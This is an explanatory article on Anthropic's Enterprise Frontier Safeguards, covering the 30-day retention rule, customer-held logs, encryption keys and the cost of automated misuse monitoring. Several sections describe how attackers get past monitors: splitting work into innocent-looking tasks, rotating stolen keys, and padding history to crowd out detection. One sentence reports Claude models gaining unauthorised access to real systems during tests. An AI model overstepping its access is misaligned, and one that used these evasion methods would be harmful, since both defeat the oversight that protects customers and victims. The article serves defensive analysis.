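# Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards: customer-held logs, automated misuse detection and the 30-day requirement

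## From the June 2026 retention rule to the November beta

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is a system that the AI company Anthropic offers to businesses using its most capable Claude models. The customer stores its prompts and the models' responses in its own cloud account. Automated systems check those records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords. When they find a suspicious pattern, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate.

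In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic to its newest models be stored for 30 days, even for businesses whose contracts said that Anthropic would store nothing. Objections to that rule led to EFS, which Anthropic opened as a public beta in November 2026.

### Fable, Mythos and zero data retention

"Mythos-class" is Anthropic's name for a tier of models much more capable than its earlier ones. The tier has two product lines, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which share one underlying model in each generation, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic's help page for business customers. Fable has additional safeguards, chiefly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is on general sale. Mythos is available only to partners Anthropic has approved. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model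 for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos would go to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, for whom Anthropic would lift some of the safeguards.

A second label, "Covered Model", determines how Anthropic treats a customer's data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines the term as a Claude model whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if someone misuses them. Anthropic refers to capability thresholds but doesn't state any, so designation rests on its own judgement. It has designated six models so far: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The special terms apply to a Covered Model on every platform that sells it, and all other Claude models remain under the customer's existing terms.

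Zero data retention (ZDR) is an agreement under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Anthropic makes exceptions where it needs the data to comply with the law or to combat misuse or harm. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers (automated checks that screen traffic) so that it can enforce its usage policy. It grants ZDR one organisation at a time, and only for eligible programming interfaces (APIs), products that run on the customer's API key, and the enterprise version of its coding tool, Claude Code. In an older version of the same terms, Anthropic warned that even under ZDR it kept any file a customer uploaded through its Files API until the customer deleted it.

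Zero data retention (ZDR) assured customers such as law firms and banks that Anthropic would not ordinarily keep copies of their confidential prompts on its servers. The June rule removed that assurance for the new models.

### The rule of 9 June

The rule took effect on the day Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, prompts and outputs stay in storage for 30 days, for trust and safety purposes, on every platform that offers the models. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The rule affected only organisations with ZDR. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, for businesses on ordinary terms, or for those using Claude's chat application on an enterprise plan.

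*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a briefing from the analyst firm Forrester, described mandatory retention as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements. This was true only for the new models. An organisation that did nothing kept its zero-retention agreement but went without them. To use Fable 5, it had to switch retention on. It could do this for a single workspace on Anthropic's own platform, but on Microsoft's cloud it had to open a separate subscription. GitHub (2026), which added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding assistant on launch day, told users that the model required data retention, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot.

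Anthropic held the retained data of customers who used Claude directly through Anthropic or through Claude Platform on AWS. When customers used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, where the cloud company runs the service, the data stayed in Amazon's or Google's cloud.

The remaining terms cover deletion, human access and training, and Anthropic has since reworded the first two. On the June page, Anthropic promised to delete data automatically after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it. The later version of that page replaces the investigation exception with one for data flagged by Anthropic's automated trust and safety systems. That looks like a lower bar, since a classifier can flag data before any person has decided there is something to investigate. The *Covered Models* page, which Anthropic updated in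 November, keeps the investigation wording and also describes the 30 days as a minimum, so Anthropic's pages do not quite agree.

None of these pages specifies how long Anthropic may keep the exceptions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, gives a two-year limit for flagged content under Anthropic's general policy. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* gave the same figure in June.

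Under the June terms, Anthropic employees could read a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small set of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that blocked copying and exporting, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. The later version keeps the approved reviewers and the log. It drops the word "serious" and gives flagged content as one example of when a person may look, whereas the June page listed the only two grounds. It also does not mention the tools that block copying, although an omission from a help page is weak evidence that Anthropic removed them. The June page referred customers to a technical white paper on the company's Trust Center for the threat model and privacy controls, but the later page does not mention the paper.

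Forrester's summary of the June terms says that Anthropic would not train on the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the September announcement of EFS, goes further, saying that the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. Neither version of the retention help page contains that promise, so a customer who wants it in writing has to look elsewhere in Anthropic's terms.

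### The objections

The first well-known objector was Microsoft, one of the companies selling the model. On 10 June The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that Microsoft's own staff could not choose Fable 5 in their internal version of GitHub Copilot. Microsoft had immediately released the model to its Copilot and Foundry customers, and its employees could still use every other Claude model because those ran under ZDR. According to Reuters, Microsoft told employees that its legal teams were evaluating the new requirements because of concerns about customer data and confidential information. Several outlets carried the story, but all relied on The Verge and its unnamed sources.

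The ARC Prize Foundation runs reasoning tests that measure whether AI models can learn something new. The tests lose their value if the questions leak into a developer's data, so the foundation requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider whose models it tests on its semi-private questions. The Batch reported in June that the foundation had declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 rather than expose those questions. The refusal followed from this standing policy and implied no special distrust of Anthropic, but for a time the company's most capable public model lacked a score that buyers and researchers use to compare models.

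On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes Anthropic's statement that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic restored them on 1 July with the 30-day rule still in force. JetStream advised people in law, medicine, finance and government to learn about the changed policy before putting another sensitive document into either model.

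Regulated firms had the most at stake. In a later announcement, Anthropic summarised their complaints. One was that a company adding a vendor to the list of those trusted with its data has to notify all of its customers and amend its contracts. Another was that many of these firms work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports, and their own reviewers have the training and clearance to read such records, while Anthropic's do not. Software companies that build on Claude were also affected, because they had made promises to their own customers. Snowflake, a data company, said in the same announcement that it promises confidentiality to every customer, and that the hard part was offering the newest models under the strictest data guarantees.

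It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* states that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but gives no count. In a risk report published on 14 August (dated in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*), Anthropic called the rule essential for catching attacks that span multiple requests. It also predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026) and would put its business at real risk, especially if competitors did not follow. The prediction is candid, but it also flatters Anthropic by presenting the rule as a sacrifice for safety. The worry about competitors was sound, since on 19 August OpenAI previewed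 a system that would look for the same kind of misuse while keeping zero retention.

### From the August reports to the public beta

The next day, Bloomberg was first to report a change at Anthropic. Sophia, reporting for Reuters on 20 August, cited a source who said Anthropic would still require business customers to retain data for 30 days but would let them keep it on their own cloud infrastructure. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm the plan on X the same day. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes his description of data in "infrastructure you own and control", with Anthropic supplying the automated monitoring.

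Sophia's source said Anthropic had been working on the changes for months and coordinating with more than 100 customers, which suggests that EFS was not a hurried answer to OpenAI, despite the timing. If the source is right, Anthropic was already designing the alternative when it defended the rule in its risk report.

Anthropic officially announced EFS on Tuesday 1 September, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* confirms. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the general release of Fable 5.1 the same day. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic's statement that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". The system was not ready, so Anthropic promised to release it in phases from later in the autumn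 and let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR until then. CX Today reported in its headline that Anthropic had dropped the requirement, while Reuters had reported that it would stay and only the storage location would change. This disagreement over the meaning of "retention" continued after the launch.

The announcement also has the fullest account of the consultation. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers in finance, healthcare, manufacturing, telecoms, law, retail and the public sector, and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud partners. Anthropic says it talked to a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, and names Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa as participants.

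The banks took part through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the chief information security officers of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. (The Center, also abbreviated ARC, is unrelated to the ARC Prize Foundation.) According to a statement in the announcement, evidently from the Center, eight of its members worked out what a systemically important bank would need before it could run the most capable models. They had to settle which party would keep the data and the encryption keys, how much the automated systems could read, and when, if ever, a person could look at the records.

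Customers told Anthropic that they had long monitored their own employees for insider risk and now wanted help monitoring AI agents in a way that met their regulators' standards. They wanted the records kept in their existing cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access policies, and they wanted only their own people to examine flagged conversations. The division of work in EFS follows these requests closely. Wells Fargo was satisfied with the result. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* attributes this statement to the bank's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma: "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them." Such praise is good evidence that the design suits large banks but poor evidence that it suits anyone else, since Anthropic chose which customers to quote and many of them had helped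 write the specification.

Anthropic was still preparing EFS when it designated Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as Covered Models on 9 November, so both models came under the 30-day default, and Anthropic extended the temporary permission to Fable 5.2. The public beta followed two weeks later, opening on 23 November at the latest and most likely on that day. The earliest of three reports, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026), was published by Engadget at 20:02 UTC on Monday 23 November and already describes enterprise customers as able to keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) followed on 24 November, and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) on 25 November.

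The beta opened on fewer platforms than Anthropic had listed in September. Pogorelec names the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, and says support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

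## Why detecting misuse takes stored traffic

Anthropic's case for storing prompts and responses comes down to five claims, each resting on the one before:

1. An attacker can spread serious misuse over many requests, each of which looks harmless.
2. To find the pattern, a monitor has to compare requests across time and across accounts.
3. It can compare only what somebody has kept.
4. Summaries won't do, so somebody has to keep the text itself.
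5. They have to keep it for weeks.

Anthropic argued the first three claims openly when it announced EFS in September. On its help page, Anthropic goes directly from those claims to keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days, without considering whether a less complete record would be enough. The evidence is good for the early claims but thin for the last two.

### Attacks made of ordinary-looking requests

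In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known case, an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used a framework of AI agents against around 30 organisations and did little of the work by hand, according to Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*. Anthropic explained that the attackers divided the work into "small, seemingly innocent tasks" and kept the purpose from Claude (Fortune, 2025). They also posed as a security firm running defensive tests. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them.

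*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is an Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the espionage group scored 100. The group had used Claude for 30 distinct attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. The group stood out because its agents chained steps together without waiting for a person, which a check on a single step cannot reveal.

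The same data also contain evidence that checking single requests can work. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, which a good filter has a fair chance of recognising from one request. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a breached network had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 overall, so the content of a request carries information about its sender. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't be used to estimate how much misuse goes unnoticed.

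Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, adds newer cases. Pogorelec's report on the EFS beta cited one in which Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha and including two undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations in education, energy, finance, government and other fields. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents running in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so each session could start with everything gathered in earlier ones. They took students' personal data in bulk from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

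This establishes that real attackers work across sessions. It is weaker evidence that detecting them requires stored traffic, because Anthropic does not explain how it noticed the operation or whether the individual requests had passed its checks. The operators also used models that the 30-day rule does not cover. Every misuse case in the threat report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, except for a case of illicit distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model. The distillation case does support storing traffic, because no single transcript would reveal the attack. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that takes roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document.

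The same blog post contains the most direct support for comparing requests. Anthropic wrote in the risk report that it had seen attackers use compromised accounts and API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software to Claude) against the customers who owned them. It said it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, but it didn't give an exact number.

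### A stolen credential over two weeks

Anthropic's threat report explains that thieves want these keys because they can sell them, run their own work at the owner's expense, and have the activity appear under the owner's name. One criminal group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacktivist ran a whole campaign on stolen keys for a month, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

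Suppose a thief obtains a claims analyst's Claude credential at an insurance company. The analyst sends about 40 requests every working day, mostly for help with letters and spreadsheets. The thief adds ten a night, including requests to explain a server's error message, summarize the company's guide to its login system, and write a script to sort a list of machine names. The company's IT staff send requests like these all day, so a check that examines each request separately passes every one.

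After two weeks, the log holds about 400 requests from the analyst and 140 from the thief. An employee who never worked at night now appears to work every night, on systems unrelated to insurance claims. The requests also move from how the network is laid out, to who has access to what, to copying data out.

Detecting these clues requires different records. Timestamps alone would reveal the night work. To notice the change of subject, a monitor needs the text or at least a label for each request, and to notice the progression it needs those labels for a week or more. Distinguishing the thief from an analyst who has joined a night-time IT project probably takes a person who can read the requests or ask the analyst.

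### How much the comparison adds

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much detection improves when a model judges a user's messages from different sessions together. They built 336 test scenarios from attacks split across separate sessions and from harmless material, and used the same language model to judge them in several ways. The model found 44.6% of the attacks when it judged each session separately. It found 72.0% when the researchers first reduced each user's history to the 20 most suspicious messages and had it judge those together. Their method, Magnet, found 75.0%. False alarms rose only slightly, with 96.2% of flags correct when the model judged sessions separately and 94.5% when it judged the selected messages.

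A gain of nearly 30 percentage points is large, but it applies to attacks that were deliberately split up. In live traffic, the gain depends on how much misuse is split up this way, and Anthropic gives no figure for that in its announcement or help pages. The tests also covered only two kinds of harm, and the simulated attackers used a single user ID and did not adapt to the monitor.

Giving a model the whole log may achieve much less. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared a monitor that judged one session at a time with one that read every incoming message in a single pass. Both had about half the detection rate on attacks rewritten to be detectable only across sessions as on attacks diluted with harmless traffic. The log was well within the length the model could accept, so the difficulty was finding the relevant fragments. A monitor that kept only the 50 highest-ranked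 fragments remained effective on both sets. Azarafrooz works at a start-up, Intrinsec AI, and tested 54 scenarios per set with one family of models and unrefined prompts, so the result is preliminary.

Monitors may also detect an attack too late to stop it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 at telling split-up attacks from harmless work, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But every monitor did poorly when it got credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. These were single conversations, and timely detection is unlikely to be easier across weeks of traffic. In the insurance example, the monitor might recognise the theft only after the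 data had gone. The company could still cancel the credential and work out what the thief took.

A careful attacker can also evade monitors that have access to request history. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a monitor that followed users across separate conversations reduced misuse, but attacks split into parts still often got past it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that history is a useful defence only where the defender can link requests to the same actor. Businesses can do this more easily than the operator of a public chatbot because they issue the credentials and know who holds them.

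None of this helps unless someone is monitoring for misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the contractors had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models.

### Could summaries replace the text?

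Known kinds of attack could probably be detected without keeping the text of past sessions. Magnet works from an expert-written list of capabilities, such as the separate components of a phishing operation. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which items on the list they supplied. Detection no longer depends on the text after that, because the system adds the marks to the user's running inventory and raises a flag once the inventory contains a set share of what some attack requires.

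In Isak and Dressman's tests, Magnet did slightly better than selecting suspicious messages and was harder to fool. When they padded the history with 25 copies of one attack session, the copies crowded out everything else, and the message selector's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%. Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

The classifier results that Anthropic keeps even under zero data retention are a cruder kind of derived data. They would be of little use against the thief at the insurance company, because 140 results of "harmless" would not reveal a pattern. A derived record has to describe what was in the request to be worth comparing with others.

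If only summaries of traffic are kept, somebody has to decide in advance what they should describe. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet detects only attacks whose components an expert has already listed. With the full text, investigators can analyze old traffic in new ways, as Anthropic has had to do. From May 2025 to April 2026, the setting that switched off its biological-weapons classifiers for data-labelling contractors also switched off the logging of flags, so there was no record of flags for that traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company ran a newer model over the transcripts it had retained. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic could not have made this check if it had kept only summaries produced by the broken system.

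This is a better argument for storing full text than those on Anthropic's help page. One example there is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get through. A counter of near-identical requests would reveal that, possibly within the hour. The page's other examples, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, make a stronger case because investigators cannot know beforehand which details will matter.

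### Why 30 days?

Help Net Security pointed out in September that Anthropic argues for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" but never for 30 days in particular. The known cases fit a 30-day period only loosely. The criminal group used a stolen key for three weeks, and the hacktivist's campaign lasted a month. A seven-day log would have held only the latest part of either campaign.

A monitor can detect misuse without seeing the whole campaign, however. In the insurance example, seven days of traffic would still include 70 of the thief's requests. But a short log loses the period before the theft. By the end of the second week, the thief is active on every night in a seven-day log, so working at night looks like the analyst's habit. A 30-day log still has 16 days of the analyst's normal behaviour for comparison. A stored profile of the analyst's usual hours and subjects would serve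 the same purpose, so this is a stronger argument for keeping a long-term record of behaviour than for storing the text itself that long.

Investigations also take time. Anthropic took ten days to investigate the 2025 espionage campaign. Under a seven-day retention limit, the oldest records would have started to expire before the investigation ended, unless someone had put them on hold.

By the same reasoning, 30 days is sometimes too short. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began to review transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest incidents it found dated to April, so a 30-day limit would have deleted those transcripts before the review began. The re-examination of the contractors' traffic went back even further. Isak and Dressman's experiment cannot show how long the limit should be, because they compared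 sessions, not days. Thirty days looks like a compromise that is long enough for most of the known stolen-key cases and short enough that customers might tolerate it.

### Who has to hold the records?

Anthropic doesn't have to store the text itself. A monitor has to be able to read the records, but it can do that in a bank's cloud account as well as in Anthropic's, provided the bank gives it access. Even under the June rule, the records of customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud stayed with Amazon and Google.

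OpenAI took a similar position when it previewed its zero-retention system. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, told reporters that risks often emerge only "when you look over time at multiple interactions", Axios reports. This is stronger evidence than another statement from Anthropic would be, because OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to say that it needed no history at all.

Storing logs with the customer works best for the stolen credential. The customer is the victim, so it has reason to investigate, and it can quickly check whether the analyst has been working at night. Customer storage works much less well for the operation against 50 organisations. Anthropic responded to that operation by banning the operators' accounts, and people running an attack from their own accounts would be unlikely to act on an alert about themselves.

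Customer-held logs also split the evidence when an attack involves several companies. The criminals in the threat report stole keys from several organisations. If a thief runs one campaign through three companies' keys, each company's log holds only part of it, and a monitor limited to one log may find nothing wrong. To see the whole campaign, someone has to compare the three logs, or at least some signal from each.

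## What the customer stores and controls

Under EFS, the insurance company in the earlier example would keep the log of its staff's requests. Control of that log involves four separate powers: storing the records, holding the encryption keys, deciding who may read the records, and checking who has read them. EFS lets the customer have a large share of each, but the automated monitoring must still be able to read the text.

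### From the prompt to the customer's storage

Suppose the insurer buys Claude directly from Anthropic, and its claims analyst asks Fable 5.2 to summarise a medical report. The model can't work on encrypted text, so Anthropic's servers process the prompt as readable text and return an answer. A record of the prompt and response then goes to a storage bucket (a named container for files) in the insurer's own cloud account. Pogorelec reports that the bucket can be in Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, depending on how the customer runs Claude. Anthropic also named Azure Blob Storage in September, but the beta does not yet cover Microsoft's platform.

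Anthropic's developer page *API and data retention* calls the contents of this record "Sealed Safety Data" but does not define the term or list what the record contains. The monitor would need at least the text, a timestamp and a user identifier.

On the same page, Anthropic gives "zero data retention" (ZDR) a second meaning. It now calls the original arrangement Legacy ZDR. Under "EFS ZDR", "not stored" means that Anthropic does not store the prompts and responses, but the customer has a copy.

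Anthropic or a cloud partner has to hold the record until it reaches the customer's bucket. Pogorelec, citing Anthropic's article on the beta, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the transfer is complete. Anthropic does not specify in *API and data retention* how long the transfer takes, or whether the record waits in memory or on disk. A few seconds in memory would differ little from Legacy ZDR, under which the servers also hold the text while they process it. If the record waited on disk for hours, Anthropic would be retaining it for a short period.

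On Amazon Bedrock, and where Google manages the Claude service, the cloud company handles this process instead of Anthropic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which predates the beta, customers who are eligible for EFS but don't use their own bucket have ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days, without sharing it with the model's developer. If a customer lets Bedrock spread requests across regions, AWS keeps each record in the region that processed the request, which could be a problem for a firm that has to keep its data in one country.

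Some data never reaches the customer's bucket. The older exception for the Files API still applies, so a medical report that a developer uploads through that API stays with Anthropic. When Claude runs code in one of Anthropic's containers, data can stay there for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that fall outside EFS ZDR, so the insurer has to monitor its own developers' use of them.

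Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations, which has a two-year limit, also applies "regardless of arrangement", which appears to include EFS. That is hard to reconcile with the assurance that Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer.

### Storage, permissions and audit logs

A customer can have one of the four powers without the others. Under the default 30-day arrangement, Anthropic stores the data, but eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of who has had access. A customer could also store the log in its own bucket and let its cloud provider control the encryption keys.

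Because the insurer owns the bucket, it can copy, move or delete records without asking anyone, and a hacker who broke into Anthropic would not find a month of the insurer's prompts there. But unlike under Legacy ZDR, there is now a single store of everything the insurer's staff have recently typed into Claude, including medical details and legal advice. The insurer has to protect that store from outsiders and from its own employees, and a court might order the insurer to hand it over.

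The insurer sets access policies that list the people and programs allowed to read the records. It could give access to three trained investigators and exclude the rest of its IT staff, but it must also give access to the monitoring system. According to Pogorelec, only automated systems on the provider's side can reach the conversations, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review them.

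The insurer's access policy cannot enforce that restriction by itself. Cloud services generally grant access to a role, a kind of account for software or staff, and check that each request comes from that role. This check can't show whether a program or a person is using the role. If the monitor belongs to Anthropic, the insurer depends on Anthropic's internal controls to keep people out.

With logging of reads turned on, the insurer could use audit logs to see when the monitor's role opened the analyst's records and how many it opened. This would help it spot suspicious access, such as a sudden bulk download. The logs would not show what happened to the text after the role had read it, so they could not prove that no employee looked at it.

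### What a customer-managed key does

A customer-managed encryption key is one the customer creates in its own account with Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's key service. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)* describes it as an optional replacement for Anthropic's default encryption.

The customer's key doesn't usually encrypt the data directly. In the common method, which OpenAI explains in a help page about its own product, the AI company generates a data key and encrypts the text with it. The company then asks the customer's key service to encrypt the data key with a master key. It can store the encrypted data key beside the text, because the encrypted key is useless alone. To read the text later, the company must send the encrypted data key back to the key service, which decrypts it only if the customer's policy allows. Anthropic uses the same technique, which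 the June version of its *Customer-managed encryption keys* called "wrapping and unwrapping data keys".

The customer's policy therefore determines what the key protects against. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* tells customers to let an Anthropic role encrypt and decrypt with the key, provided that each request carries the customer's organisation ID. Those instructions cover chats, files and other data that Claude stores for customers, not the EFS bucket. But any monitor that reads an encrypted EFS log needs the same right to decrypt, because it can't detect a request for malware, or compare this week's requests with last week's, while the text is encrypted.

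So the monitor can read the log despite the insurer's key, but the key protects the log from anyone who obtains the stored files without permission to use the key, such as a thief who copies them from the cloud company's disks. The key also lets the insurer shut the monitor out and provides a further audit trail. Anthropic says the cloud provider's logs record every operation it performs with a customer's key. For data that Claude stores, the key covers only what Claude writes after the customer enables it, and older records stay under Anthropic's own keys.

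### Revoked keys, failed writes and early deletion

The current version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* confirms that a customer can remove Anthropic's access to the key. Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK*, from June, warns that Anthropic cannot recover data if the customer deletes or disables the key. The customer bears the loss when the data is ordinary chats and files, whereas revoking the monitor's access to an EFS log would leave the records in place but stop the monitoring.

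Anthropic would then have to refuse the insurer's requests or let it use a Covered Model without any check across sessions. Anthropic does not say which it would do in its September announcement or in *API and data retention*. Refusing would be consistent with how it treats other customers, since the API already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations that haven't turned on the required retention. However, it is easier to check a retention setting than to check whether a key in someone else's account still works.

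A failed write raises a similar problem. Suppose a mistake in the insurer's access policy stops new records from entering the bucket. Anthropic could withhold each answer until it had stored the record, but then a storage fault would also take Claude out of service. It could answer immediately and retry the write, keeping a copy in the meantime. Or it could discard the record and leave a gap in the log. Retrying best fits the assurance that Anthropic keeps no copy once the transfer is complete, but *API and data retention* does not describe Anthropic's procedure. The choice affects privacy as well as safety, because retrying during a long fault could leave days of the insurer's prompts with Anthropic.

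The insurer might also delete records early. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data retention policy* reported in September that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies", which doesn't make clear whether they may choose less than 30 days. Cloud storage services offer locks that prevent deletion before a set date, but neither the announcement nor *API and data retention* mentions that customers must use one.

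Early deletion would be most harmful if the person misusing Claude worked for the customer. An administrator who misused Claude and managed the bucket could delete the evidence before anyone reviewed it. A customer can reduce this risk by assigning the bucket to staff who don't run its Claude systems.

### Which controls are optional

Anthropic announced customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. Customers can turn on the ones they need, so a company that "uses EFS" may not hold its own logs or keys. In Anthropic's developer documentation, turning off human review by Anthropic is also a separate setting from EFS ZDR. A hospital checking a software supplier would have to ask about each control.

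Anthropic promised in September that none of the three would change the model's behaviour, API prices or rate limits, but they do remove some features. Under EFS ZDR, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, which are sets of requests submitted for later processing, and does not run sessions in Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for AI agents. A customer that only turns off Anthropic's human review loses the same two services.

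Under EFS ZDR, adding a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs for Covered Models. This feature makes Claude reply in a fixed format that other software can read. If the insurer's claims system depends on it, the insurer has to redesign the system, use another model or do without its own key. The conflict may arise because Anthropic caches the customer's format definitions for up to 24 hours, but Anthropic doesn't give a reason on that page.

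Customers also have to apply for EFS, and completing the application form does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page. Anthropic may change or withdraw its permission for transitional ZDR before customers move to EFS, including in response to misuse.

### What the log costs

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS. A customer that keeps the log in its own account pays its cloud provider for storage, writes, reads and egress (data transfer out of the provider's network).

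The amount depends partly on whether the log repeats old text. A program that uses Claude normally resends the whole conversation with every request. As an illustration, take a session of 100 turns in which the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) each turn. The first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 100,000. Together they contain:

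1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

Only 100,000 of these tokens are new. At four bytes per token, logging every request in full takes 20.2 megabytes, while logging only the new text takes 0.4 megabytes.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 such sessions a day and keeps records for 30 days. The table assumes prices of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month for storage, $5 per million writes and 9 cents per gigabyte for egress, which have long been Amazon S3's basic list prices in its main US region. It also assumes one write per request and leaves out the final response, compression and the small charge for each read.

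| Monthly amount | Every request in full | New text only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data stored | 606 GB | 12 GB |
| Storage | $13.94 | $0.28 |
| 3 million writes | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Egress, if each record leaves the network once | $54.54 | $1.08 |
| Total | $83.48 | $16.36 |

Repetition multiplies the volume by 50, but the bill stays small, far below the cost of the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens. At that price, the 3 billion new tokens in the 30,000 monthly sessions would cost $24,000, even if all the repeated text were free.

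The storage bill could increase considerably if the monitor reads the log often. If it copied the full 30 days of records out of the cloud provider's network every day, egress fees would come to about $1,600 a month. There might be no egress fees if the monitor ran in the same cloud region as the bucket.

Attachments can also make the log much larger. A 20-megabyte scanned report that the program resends on all 100 turns adds 2 gigabytes to a full log, about 100 times as much as the text. If every session included one, the company would store roughly 60 terabytes, at about $1,400 a month. Anthropic accepts requests of up to 128 megabytes on its own API. Customers have a reason to resend documents with each request, because files they upload separately fall outside EFS ZDR.

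Anthropic does not specify in *API and data retention* whether EFS logs each request in full. In November it introduced message threads, which let a program send only its new messages while Anthropic holds the rest of the conversation in memory. But under EFS ZDR, the API rejects some requests that use threads, and Anthropic tells developers to send the full conversation instead. Anthropic then receives the earlier messages again, though it could remove the repeated text before writing to the bucket.

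For most companies, staff time will probably cost more than storage. Somebody has to maintain the bucket, the keys and the access policies, and investigate the alerts.

### Why large firms want custody

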